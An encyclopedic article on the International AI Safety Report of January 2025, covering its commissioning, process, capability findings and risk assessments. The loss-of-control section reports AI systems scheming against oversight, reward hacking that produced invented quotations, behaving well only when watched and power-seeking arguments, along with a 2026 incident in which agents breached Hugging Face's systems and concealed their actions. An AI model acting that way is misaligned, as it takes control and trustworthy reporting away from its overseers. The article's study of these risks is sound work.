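# The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 and its presentation at the Paris summit

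## Commissioning and writing the report

The International AI Safety Report is a review of the scientific evidence on what the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can do, what risks it brings and how people can reduce them. An interim version appeared in May 2024. The first full edition came out on 29 January 2025, shortly before governments met in Paris for the AI Action Summit, and the work has since continued as a series. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner, chaired the work. Thirty countries, the United Nations (UN), the European Union (EU) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) nominated a panel to advise him, and the UK government provided most of the staff. The contributors read existing research rather than running new experiments. They set out, mainly for policymakers, where researchers agree,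 where they disagree and where evidence is missing.

### The mandate from Bletchley Park

The proposal came from Rishi Sunak, then the UK's Prime Minister. On 26 October 2023, a week before he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, he argued that governments could not work together on AI's risks without a shared understanding of them. He wanted a global panel of experts to publish a "State of AI Science" report. His model, as the text of the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) shows, was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that has assessed climate science for governments since 1988. It is easy to see why. The IPCC has produced six large assessments, and Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, ties each of them closely to international climate policy, such as the Kyoto protocol and the Paris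 agreement. (Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was himself one of the AI report's writers.)

According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants thought the understanding of frontier AI was fragmented and incomplete, and wanted future decisions on safety to be based on evidence. On 2 November the countries at the summit agreed to support a report. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) announced that every country would nominate experts and that Bengio would serve as chair.

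The countries agreed only to support the report, while the UK commissioned it, citing its role as host. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a one-page statement from the summit's last day, had already set much of the report's form: a narrow scope, a summary of existing research, no policy recommendations, publication before the next summit and a secretariat that the UK would set up. Bengio sat on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board and, according to The Logic's *Bengio's landmark report clocks pace of AI advances, potential risks*, already advised the Canadian and UK governments.

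### What the report covers

The governments at Bletchley talked about "frontier AI", but Bengio's team settled on "general-purpose AI". The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, 2025) defines the term separately for models and systems. An AI *model*, such as GPT-4, is the mathematical core of an application. It counts as general-purpose if it can handle many different kinds of task, either as it stands or after someone has adapted it. Adapting it may mean training it further on a smaller dataset, wording its instructions in a particular way or building it into other software. An AI *system*, such as the ChatGPT app, combines one or more models with the other components that make them useful, and it is general-purpose if it is based on a general-purpose model. The difference matters because a safeguard such as a content filter can be part of the system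 but absent from the bare model.

The definition covers more than chatbots. AlphaFold-3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, qualifies because the tasks within structural biology are distinct enough. A system can also meet the definition while falling far short of "artificial general intelligence", the usual name for a possible future AI that equals or surpasses people at all or almost all cognitive tasks. The report focuses on general-purpose AI systems at least as capable as the best of late 2024.

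The International AI Safety Report does not examine the benefits of general-purpose AI, though it calls them vast. It also excludes "narrow" AI, which does one task or a few similar ones, though it notes that such AI can lead to biased hiring and car crashes. It omits lethal autonomous weapons because other forums deal with them. The report does not discuss how regulation might affect the speed of AI development, and it recommends no policies.

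Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, considered this narrow scope a limitation. They noted that recommendation algorithms and facial recognition already have large effects on societies, and that many countries care at least as much about AI's benefits as about its risks. But they also recognized that a wider scope would slow the work and make disagreement more likely to derail it. The narrow scope was probably right for a first report on a short deadline, though it means that readers cannot judge from the report alone whether a given use of AI is worthwhile.

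### How the contributors produced it

The UK government published the rules on 1 February 2024 in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short set of principles and procedures. Under them, each country chose its own member of the Expert Advisory Panel. The panel was to meet at least twice for each report, comment on drafts and advise the Chair. It had 32 members when the UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report* introduced it, and 33 after the OECD joined.

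The Chair appointed everyone else. Sören Mindermann of Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, was scientific lead, and Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center was lead writer. They worked with 28 other writers, most of them from universities and research institutes, and 32 senior advisers, including the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Arvind Narayanan and Andrew Yao.

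Bengio and his colleagues count 96 experts, which matches the total of the Chair, the two leads, the 28 writers, the 32 advisers and the 33 panel members. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) and the abstract of the report's preprint both give 100, which looks like rounding. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) makes a more important mistake by describing all 96 as nominees of governments and international organisations, when only the 33 panel members were.

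The writers considered evidence published before 5 December 2024. (Bengio added a note on OpenAI's o3 model, which came later.) They did not insist on peer review, because too much AI research appears without it. They looked instead for signs of quality:

- an original contribution that advances the field
- thorough and accurate use of earlier research
- a fair discussion of possible objections
- a clear account of the methods and the reasons for choosing them
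- open acknowledgement of the methods' limits
- influence among scientists

These are sensible things to look for, but the writers weighed them by judgement rather than with a scoring system, so two careful teams could apply the same list and choose different sources. Bommasani contrasts this with public health, where a formal scheme called GRADE rates evidence before it can inform policy.

Nineteen civil society bodies and fourteen companies then commented on drafts. The civil society bodies included the Ada Lovelace Institute, RAND and the Royal Society, and the companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu. OpenAI is not on the list of reviewers.

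In the last step, a near-final text went to the panel. The Chair and the secretariat were to seek consensus among its members. If they could not reach it, the Chair would decide, and a member who still objected could have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix. Under the procedures, the Chair makes the final decisions on the report's scope, writers and content, including its wording.

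The report lists eight secretariat staff at the AI Safety Institute, the UK government body that tests advanced AI, and two at Mila. They handled the recruitment of writers, worked with governments to form the panel, convened it, collected its comments, coordinated the resulting edits and organised the outside review. They also advised the Chair on whom to appoint and on making the text suitable for policymakers. The UK has continued to host the secretariat since publication, pending a permanent home.

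### From the interim report to the full one

Seventy-five experts led by Bengio produced the interim report, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), in about six months, in time for the AI Seoul Summit. In a closing note, Bengio acknowledged two shortcuts. He had excluded companies to avoid conflicts of interest and had taken comments from very few civil society groups. Because companies drive most advances in AI and publish research that the report cites, he asked them, along with civil society, to submit evidence for the full version.

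The full report is much longer than the interim version, with its conclusion beginning on page 214 instead of page 83. The writers dropped the separate chapter on methods for assessing AI and organized the report around three questions: what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings, and what techniques exist for managing them. They added a section on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They also set out evidence gaps and the main challenges for policymakers.

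The interim report ends with a page headed "Differing views", which the January 2025 report does not have. Both entries on the page come from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's panel member. He found the interim report's general tone "excessively negative" and feared that policymakers would conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever they did, which would weaken the report's effect on them. He asked for later editions to cover AI's effects on education, democratic processes and the information ecosystem, as well as regulatory approaches that might reduce societal risk. He also wanted them to cover human rights assessments, whose absence he called a significant omission.

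The full report has no page of dissent. Bengio and colleagues state at the outset that the contributors still differ on questions "minor and major", and they set out the range of views where experts disagree. On whether people might lose control of AI within several years, for example, they record that some experts consider this implausible, some consider it likely, and some see a modest likelihood that deserves attention because the harm could be so severe. A policymaker can learn more about the science from this than from a dissent on tone, but less about the panel, because the views are not attributed to named people or countries. Seoighe and his colleagues may have been content with the full report, or they may just not have chosen to publish an objection.

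His comments seem to have influenced the full report. Its opening pages include the remark, absent from the interim report's opening, that most of the time, in most applications, AI helps people and organisations to be more effective. His request for regulatory approaches conflicted with the rule against policy recommendations, and the full report still does not compare those approaches.

### How independent was it?

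The UK government says on its launch page that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". Bengio and his colleagues make the more modest and much more defensible claim that the writers collectively had full discretion over the report's content.

*The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), an article about a newer UN body, distinguishes between independence from states and independence from industry. This distinction is also useful for the International AI Safety Report.

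Governments had influence over the report. Eight of the 33 panel members worked in national ministries or departments, including Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce and Chris Johnson, chief scientific adviser in the UK department that had commissioned the report. Bengio wrote in the interim report that the panel helped shape the scope and later commented on the whole draft. The UK had chosen Bengio as Chair and outlined the scope before he started, and its staff coordinated the edits. But no government had a veto, since nothing in the procedures let an official remove a sentence against Bengio's will. He wrote that the UK's agreement to the scientists' "complete independence" had been important to him.

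It is less clear who agreed to those procedures. Pouget and colleagues write that the UK established them unilaterally, whereas the UK government says that the Chair and the panel agreed them. The UK published the rules on the day it announced the panel's members, so the panel may well have approved them but can hardly have had long to shape them. (Pouget and colleagues are not complete outsiders, incidentally: the names of two of them, Claire Dennis and Kwan Yee Ng, also appear among the report's secretariat and writers.)

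Companies had less formal standing than governments, though Japan's nominee to the panel, Hiroaki Kitano, came from Sony. The other companies were reviewers, and the writers could ignore their comments. It is hard to tell whether they did. IPCC authors reply in writing to every comment on their first two drafts, and those replies are meant to be published (IPCC 2024). The AI report's procedures don't require this. The UK government says only that the Chair and writers considered all feedback and included it where needed. No published correspondence shows whether Meta's comments changed the section on open-weight models, which Meta itself releases. This seems a more serious gap than the presence of companies as such, and closing it would have taken little effort.

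The IPCC gives governments far more power over wording than the International AI Safety Report did. Its member governments go through each summary for policymakers line by line, in session with the scientists, until they agree on the text. They then accept the long underlying report without negotiating its wording. IPCC (2024), a fact sheet on approval, presents this as a way to make the summary clearer, with the scientists there to keep it consistent with the evidence. De Pryck, in *Governmental Approval*, stresses that governments share ownership of the summary once they have approved it.

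The drawback is political bargaining over findings. In September 2013 the IPCC's authors wanted to tell governments that warming rises almost in line with the total carbon dioxide ever emitted, an idea known as the carbon budget. *Changing climate change*, a study of that episode, recounts how China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the reference to cumulative emissions, which was the last part of the summary to be approved. The finding, which its authors had prepared to defend, stayed in. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) held that the need for consensus had exposed the IPCC to governments that preferred conservative estimates of risk, and that its reports had tended to understate the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of projections.

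Bengio's arrangement avoids that bargaining, but it also means governments have less ownership of the findings. A disclaimer in the front matter states that the report does not represent the views of any government that supported it, so ministers have not endorsed findings they may dislike. The process also did not aim to settle disputes among scientists. Sunak had spoken of an international scientific consensus, but Bommasani describes the report's purpose as gathering evidence and noting whatever consensus already exists. IPCC authors, by contrast, meet repeatedly to try to reach agreement, and use a fixed vocabulary of likelihoods where they cannot.

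Bengio's team produced the report faster than a typical IPCC assessment, delivering an interim version in six months and the full one in under fifteen. Pouget and colleagues estimate that an IPCC assessment typically takes five to seven years. On that schedule, the governments that met at Bletchley Park would have received their first report between late 2028 and late 2030.

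## Judging what AI can do and how fast it will advance

The International AI Safety Report judged general-purpose AI mainly by published results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for measuring and comparing AI systems. It reported that scores on many benchmarks rose steeply in 2024, but it did not treat any single score as reliable or predict how long the rise would last.

### Why single scores mislead

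The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the interim report of May 2024, explains that researchers see only what a system does with particular inputs and have to infer its capabilities from this. The result depends on which questions they choose and how they word them.

What a model can do also depends on what people add after its main training, such as worked examples, software tools or further training on a smaller dataset. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a review of 16 such additions. They generally took less than 1% of the computation used in the main training, yet improved the model about as much as five times more training would have. A low score in January is therefore weak evidence that the same model will still fail at the task in June.

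High scores can also be misleading. Some models' training data included benchmark answers, and some results did not hold up when researchers repeated the tests on new data. Researchers also had no standard way to measure how much an AI system improves people's performance, though for many risks this matters more than what the system can do alone.

### What the tests showed

One of the sharpest rises in scores was on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. People without PhD-level expertise cannot answer them correctly even with internet access. GPT-4 scored 33% in June 2023, slightly better than guessing. GPT-4o reached 49% in May 2024, and OpenAI's o1-preview reached 70% that September, matching experts with a PhD in each question's field.

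Progress in programming was similarly fast. SWE-bench tests whether AI agents, which plan and act towards a goal with little or no human oversight, can solve real software engineering problems. The best system solved 22% of a high-quality subset of these problems in April 2024 and 45% in August.

In another evaluation, agents attempted 77 tasks, from exploiting simple website flaws to training machine-learning models. Agents built on GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved nearly 40% of them, about the same as people who had 30 minutes for each task. Such comparisons depend heavily on the time limit. In separate experiments on AI research engineering, agents from 2024 did better than human experts when both had two hours or less, but the experts made better use of extra time and did better when they had eight hours.

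The report sets these results against some odd failures. In two studies, adding obviously irrelevant sentences to primary-school maths problems sharply reduced models' accuracy, by 17.5% for a preview version of o1. Models also failed long problems more often than expected. If a system has a 2% chance of error at each step, it should fail about 18% of ten-step problems, but two studies found that error rates grew faster with the number of steps than this kind of calculation predicts.

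Some researchers concluded that AI systems "cannot perform genuine logical reasoning" and were repeating memorised patterns. But AI systems had performed at medal level on new problems from international olympiads in mathematics and computer science, whose solutions they could not have memorised. The International AI Safety Report pointed out that a single model can both memorise and reason. This seems right, and it means a good score on hard science questions is a poor guide to how a system will handle an easy question that is worded unusually.

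### Inference scaling

The biggest change since the interim report was inference scaling, in which developers let a trained model use more computation on each problem. Until then, they had mostly improved models by training them on more data with more computing power.

The o1 model does this by writing a long "chain of thought" before it answers, breaking the problem into steps and trying different approaches. On qualifying exams for the International Mathematical Olympiad, o1 scored 83% and GPT-4o scored 13%. Longer thinking explains only part of this gap, because OpenAI had also trained o1 on its own chains of thought, so that it learned which lines of reasoning tended to succeed. Another method is to have the model produce many answers and pick the best one.

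Two studies found that performance rises roughly with the logarithm of the computation used on each problem, so each tenfold increase in computation yields a similar improvement. Inference scaling can therefore make an existing model much better, but the computation required grows quickly.

The full report also changed the interim report's list of things that AI could not do. It replaced "developing entirely novel complex ideas" with independently carrying out long projects, such as programming or research that takes several days. The new item is easier to check because people can measure how long a project takes.

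### Training compute and the hundredfold forecast

Training compute is the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It matters because of "scaling laws", which describe how much better models get at predicting the next word of a text as developers increase compute. These laws have held over million-fold to billion-fold increases in compute. But they are observed regularities, not laws of nature, and researchers cannot use them to predict when a model will acquire a specific skill.

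The training compute of leading models had grown about fourfold a year. If that continues, the largest models will use 4³ = 64 times as much compute as the largest models of 2023 after three years, and 4⁷ = 16,384 times as much after seven. The International AI Safety Report rounds these figures to 100-fold by the end of 2026 and 10,000-fold by 2030. Exactly fourfold growth would reach the rounded figures in 3.3 and 6.6 years, so they fit the trend well. The interim report had forecast between 40-fold and 100-fold by the end of 2026.

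Training methods were also improving. In language modelling, the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year, or 27-fold over three years. At that rate, a model trained with 100 times the compute and 2026 methods would match one trained with 2,700 times the compute and 2023 methods.

The writers thought that growth at this rate was probably feasible until 2030, but they named several bottlenecks:

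- **Money.** Computation becomes only about 1.35 times cheaper each year, so fourfold growth in compute requires developers to spend about three times more each year. The report expects pre-training (the main stage of training) to cost over $1 billion for some models by 2027.
- **Energy.** The largest training runs of 2030 would need 1 to 5 gigawatts. One company had already bought a data centre with a supply of 960 megawatts.
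- **Chips.** A new chip factory takes three to five years to build. It is also hard to move data quickly enough between very large numbers of chips, which could rule out runs somewhere between 10,000 and 10 million times the size of GPT-4's.
- **Data.** Developers could use up the text that people have put on the internet by 2030. They can also train on images, video and text that AI itself produces, but AI-produced data works best in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

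### Why the experts disagreed about the pace

The International AI Safety Report concluded that progress in the coming months and years could be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. Much of the disagreement was about whether more compute would fix the failures described above. Sceptics held that current systems lack common sense, an understanding of cause and effect and a grasp of the physical world, and that only new ideas could supply these. Such breakthroughs are rare, and developers may need years to put them to use. Others replied that scaling had overcome many earlier limits. GPT-1, for example, could rarely write a coherent paragraph.

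AI might advance extremely rapidly if it sped up AI research itself, since each improvement would help bring about the next. Developers were already using AI to write code, select training data and help design chips. According to the report, few people had studied how this would affect the pace of progress.

The 2025 report's range, from slow to extremely rapid progress, describes the disagreement honestly, but almost any outcome would have fit it, and the report did not give the likelihood of each. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is more useful here. It sets out four scenarios for 2030 and cites a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two years. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among "superforecasters", who are skilled at forecasting in general.

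### The o3 results and the Chair's note

In the weeks between the writers' cut-off date and publication, OpenAI shared early test results for a new model, o3. It did much better than any earlier model on some of the field's hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. Bengio responded by adding a Chair's note before the report's key findings.

He wrote that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test (ARC-AGI, according to the note's chart) that many experts, including him, had thought out of reach until recently. He took the results as evidence that progress might stay fast or even accelerate, and that inference scaling might overcome some earlier limits. He asked readers to remember, when reading the risk assessments, that AI had become more capable since the team wrote them. He limited his claims because nobody outside OpenAI yet had information about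 how o3 performed on real, open-ended work.

Bengio added that inference scaling makes models more expensive to use, but that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown with its R1 model that researchers were bringing the costs down. He was right that costs were falling. In *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, Stewart (2026) summarises a study which found that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology.

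When the report came out, it was less than two months behind the research but already out of date on the question its experts found hardest. Careful writing could not have prevented this, because a large team that publishes once a year needs time to review and agree on its text, and AI development continues in the meantime. The team later began publishing shorter Key Updates between editions.

### The compute forecast in late 2026

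The hundredfold forecast comes due at the end of 2026. The largest training run of 2023 with a publicly reported figure, for a model called Inflection-2, used 10²⁵ FLOP. A hundredfold increase on that would be 10²⁷. (The target could be higher, since OpenAI did not disclose the figure for GPT-4.)

The trend seemed intact at the end of 2025. Bengio and colleagues judged that the largest runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, which is consistent with the 1.6 × 10²⁶ that two years of fourfold annual growth would give. They put recent growth slightly higher, at fivefold a year. Their projections for 2030 are inconsistent. One is 125-fold growth, which would take three years at fivefold a year, and the other is about 3,000-fold, which would take five.

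The evidence for 2026 is patchier. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as saying in December that its frontier Claude models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and often considerably less, including the later stages of training. A commenter replied that the claim covers only "most" of the year's Claude models, so the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also names extra training compute as a likely reason for Mythos Preview's jump in capability.

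None of these figures reaches 10²⁷. Some company may have done a run of that size without disclosing it, so the forecast could still be right. But most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, used at most a tenth of the predicted compute.

Chip supply may be part of the reason. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If training runs grew fourfold a year, they would take up a growing share of that capacity, which companies also need for research and to serve users.

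Capabilities kept rising quickly all the same, because developers found other ways to improve their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes this point about pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the main stage of training. A lower loss is better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. The Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of his figures, with scores on a capability index called AECI:

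| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, yet o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text but scored below o1 and o3. The January 2025 report described both kinds of scaling but gave a numerical forecast only for training compute, which turned out to be an incomplete guide to what models could do.

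### Which limits still hold

The report lists three kinds of task that, according to most experts, general-purpose AI could not do at the start of 2025.

Bengio and colleagues kept household robotics on their list of AI's limits in February 2026. By then some robots could follow an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" in an unfamiliar but controlled setting, though they still coped badly with oddly shaped objects and unexpected events. This limit probably still holds, although evidence from February is already rather old for this field.

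**Consistently avoiding false statements.** The second edition words this limit a little differently, saying that AI could not generate text free of false statements "with very high reliability". Even systems that did well on complex tasks invented citations and facts. This is the limit most likely to have still held at the end of the year, because a system that makes only occasional errors does not avoid them "consistently".

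**Multi-day programming or research projects** were also still on the list in February 2026. The best systems succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person just over two hours, and 80% of the time only on tasks of about 25 minutes. Later in the year, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the testing organisation METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could do tasks that take a human professional at least 16 hours, or about two working days. This was near the limit of what METR's existing tasks could measure.

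AI has therefore passed the limit for well-defined programming tasks, though not with the reliability an employer would want. METR's usual measure is the length of task at which a system succeeds half the time. The second edition was also out of date within months.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Their answer to whether AI could automate the organisation's work was "not yet". Epoch AI also publishes the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and so helps to fill a gap that Bengio's team identified in 2025. Models have kept setting records on this index, but Epoch AI still had to try them on real work to find out whether they could do it.

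It remains hard to tell how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic attributed the gains behind Mythos Preview to human researchers but withheld the details from the public. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much of AI research and development AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic published a first snapshot of its own figures and plans to let independent evaluators monitor such measures.

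METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides an outside check. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance faster. Even with full access to that evidence, researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it.

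## Assessing the risks and the ways to reduce them

The *International AI Safety Report* sorts risks into three classes, according to where the harm comes from.

| Class | Source of harm | Risks covered |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | People use AI to do harm | Fake content that hurts individuals, manipulation of public opinion, cyber offence, biological and chemical attacks |
| Malfunctions | AI does harm that its users did not intend | Unreliable output, bias, loss of control |
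| Systemic risks | Society comes to use AI widely | Labour market disruption, the gap between countries in AI research, market concentration, environmental damage, privacy violations, copyright infringement |

The International AI Safety Report also separated established harms from emerging ones. Scams, non-consensual intimate images, child sexual abuse material, privacy violations and biased or unreliable output were already happening, though nobody had reliable figures on how often fake content hurt people. Large-scale job losses, AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control were emerging risks. Some experts thought these were decades away, while others expected harm to whole societies within a few years.

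Covering speculative risks alongside proven ones could lend the speculative ones undue credibility. The International AI Safety Report addresses this by stating the strength of the evidence for each risk, and it plainly calls loss of control hypothetical. That is fair, although the word "emerging" suggests that a risk is on its way, which some of the experts doubted. The second edition covers only emerging risks and leaves out topics such as bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. This made the series more coherent, but policymakers can no longer use it to compare uncertain dangers with harms that people already suffer.

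### Biological and chemical attacks

In early tests, GPT-4 correctly answered 60–75% of a set of questions relevant to biological weapons, but studies of several models found that they did not significantly improve on plans that people made using only the internet.

In OpenAI's tests of o1 in September 2024, evaluators rated the model's plans for producing biological weapons above those of experts with a PhD 72% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. They preferred its laboratory instructions to the experts' 80% of the time, up from 55% for GPT-4. Some of its answers contained details that the evaluators could not find online. OpenAI concluded that o1 could meaningfully help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats, and raised its assessment of the model's biological risk from "low" to "medium".

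These tests measured only written plans. Developing a weapon also takes materials, expertise and skilled physical work, and state weapons programmes have failed at mass production and dispersal. o1 also left out crucial safety information, such as when an experiment would produce an explosive substance. OpenAI did not test how much o1 would help novices, so the move to "medium" rested on evidence about experts, who need help least. Nobody had published a study of novices doing laboratory work with AI instructions.

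AI tools for biological design had improved too. AlphaFold 3 correctly predicted how proteins bind to small molecules in 90% of cases, compared with 42% for the previous best method. Such predictions help chemists design medicines, but they could also help someone design a toxic agent. Content filters are of limited use because the dangerous outputs overlap heavily with the beneficial ones.

Experts disagreed about how much all this mattered. The question was hard to settle because much of the evidence about attackers and their technical difficulties is classified, and international treaties limit what researchers may test.

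By 2026 there was also concern that AI models could help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices meaningfully. The tests did not show that the models would do so, but there are far more novices than experts, so even modest help for them could matter more than help for experts.

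### Cyber offence

The evidence on hacking came mostly from contests and exercises, and the results varied widely. On tasks from the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest to find and fix flaws in real open source software, o1 detected 79% of vulnerabilities without human help, compared with 21% for GPT-4o. On Cybench, a set of security exercises, the best score rose only from 10% to 17.5% between March and June 2024. Without guidance, models could not solve any exercise that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes.

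This is partly because finding a flaw in code is easier than breaking into a system. An AI looking for flaws can read the source code, but to break in it has to explore an unfamiliar system, revise its approach and get every step right, because a single wrong character can ruin the attempt. OpenAI kept o1's cyber risk rating at "low".

As with other benchmarks, the scores may be too high because models saw the answers during training. They could also be too low, because near misses usually count as failures, although a person with moderate experience could often finish the job.

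Since the interim report, AI had progressed from simple exercises to finding flaws in real software. Google's Big Sleep system helped find a previously unknown vulnerability in SQLite, a widely used database program, and the discovery led to a fix. State-sponsored hackers were using AI for more routine work, such as translating technical papers, studying published vulnerabilities and correcting scripts.

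It remained unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, AI was likely to favour attackers only if it automated their work without automating the matching defences, or if they had better access to advanced AI than some defenders did. The second condition is plausible, since a hospital with old software and a small security budget may take a long time to adopt new defences, and even a finished fix takes time to install. Restricting research on attacks would not be a simple solution, because defenders also need that research.

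In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues cite growing evidence, mainly from AI companies' own security analyses, that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real attacks. The January 2025 report stated that no published AI system had yet broken into a real network autonomously. But in the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body of 40 experts.

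### Loss of control

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. It could happen passively, if people handed important decisions to AI systems and stopped checking those decisions because the systems were too fast or opaque, or because people trusted them too much. The International AI Safety Report concentrates on the active kind, in which an AI system undermines oversight, for example by hiding what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down.

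Active loss of control requires an AI system that can undermine oversight and does so. The *International AI Safety Report* lists ten capabilities that might contribute, including deception, persuasion, hacking and the ability to develop other AI. Researchers do not know which combination would be enough. They agreed that the systems of early 2025 fell well short, but one organisation that tested o1 for OpenAI found it capable of simple "scheming", or pursuing a goal by evading human oversight. The report describes the advances since its interim version as modest.

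A capable system might use such abilities because someone instructs it to, but most of the debate is about misalignment, a system's tendency to act against the intentions of its developers and users. Developers can cause misalignment by rewarding the wrong behaviour. In one study, people had too little time to judge an AI system's summaries properly, and their feedback taught it to write summaries that were more convincing but less accurate, some with invented quotations.

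A system can also learn the wrong lesson from correct rewards. Researchers rewarded an AI for picking up a coin in a video game, but the coin always appeared in the same place. When they moved the coin, the AI ignored it and went to the old location. A more capable system might learn to behave well only when someone is watching. The report found little evidence on how likely this was in practice.

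There is also a theoretical argument that a capable system would have a reason to avoid oversight whatever its goal, because almost any goal is harder to achieve if an overseer might interfere. One researcher gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee: "You can't fetch the coffee when you're dead." Some mathematical models support this idea, suggesting that most ways a sufficiently capable, goal-directed system could generalise from its training would lead it to seek power or undermine control.

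The argument is weakest where it moves from "most possible ways" to "likely". Some of the main models treat every way of generalising as equally probable, but in real training some ways are more probable than others. These models also assume that an AI system has well-defined goals, which researchers cannot yet observe directly. The argument is a reason to investigate the risk, but it cannot be used to estimate how probable the risk is.

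Experts disagreed about whether humans would lose control of AI, with some considering it implausible and others likely. The International AI Safety Report judged that AI was unlikely to gain the necessary capabilities within several years unless progress was extremely rapid. Experts also disagreed about the consequences. Some researchers feared human extinction, but nobody had described the path to catastrophe in more than broad strokes. Uncontrolled spread need not be catastrophic, since computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

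In September 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the Hugging Face breach. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that three conditions for loss of control had come together outside the laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel saw the immediate lesson as people having overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control.

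This is stronger evidence than anything in the January 2025 report, which relied largely on laboratory studies. But the brief defines loss of control more broadly than the report did, as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The 2025 definition also required having no clear way to regain control, and people did halt this incident. The brief is also not wholly independent confirmation of the earlier report, because Bengio had a leading role in both.

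Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treated the breach mainly as a technical failure of alignment and neglected corporate liability. They have a point about emphasis, though the panel did name poor security practice as the immediate lesson. The two explanations are also compatible, since a company can train a misaligned agent and then fail to contain it. The objection applies less to the January 2025 report, which discusses how competition can lead companies to cut corners on safety and why courts may struggle to assign liability.

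### Jobs and open-weight models

One study in the report estimated that current AI could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones, with effects ranging from helping workers to replacing them. AI raised the productivity of customer service agents by 14% on average. But four months after ChatGPT's release, job postings for writers on one online platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%.

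Some economists thought widespread automation and falling wages were possible within ten years, while others expected no sudden change. They differed over how fast AI would improve and how quickly businesses would adopt it. Evidence since the interim report suggested that people were adopting AI faster than they had adopted the internet or personal computers. New jobs may eventually make up for lost ones, but workers who lose their jobs can earn 5–30% less for up to 20 years, even after finding new work.

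Open-weight models affect many of the other risks. People who download one can remove its safeguards and adapt it to a harmful purpose, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Llama 3.1, one of the largest such models at the time, fits on a USB stick. Open weights also let researchers look for flaws and let speakers of minority languages adapt models they could not afford to train.

Since the interim report, researchers had broadly agreed to judge the release of open models by marginal risk, which is how much a release adds to the risk that people already face from closed models, internet search or other technologies. Studies of chatbots from 2023 found no significant addition to biological risk, because people could find similar information online. Open image generators led to a significant increase in sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented.

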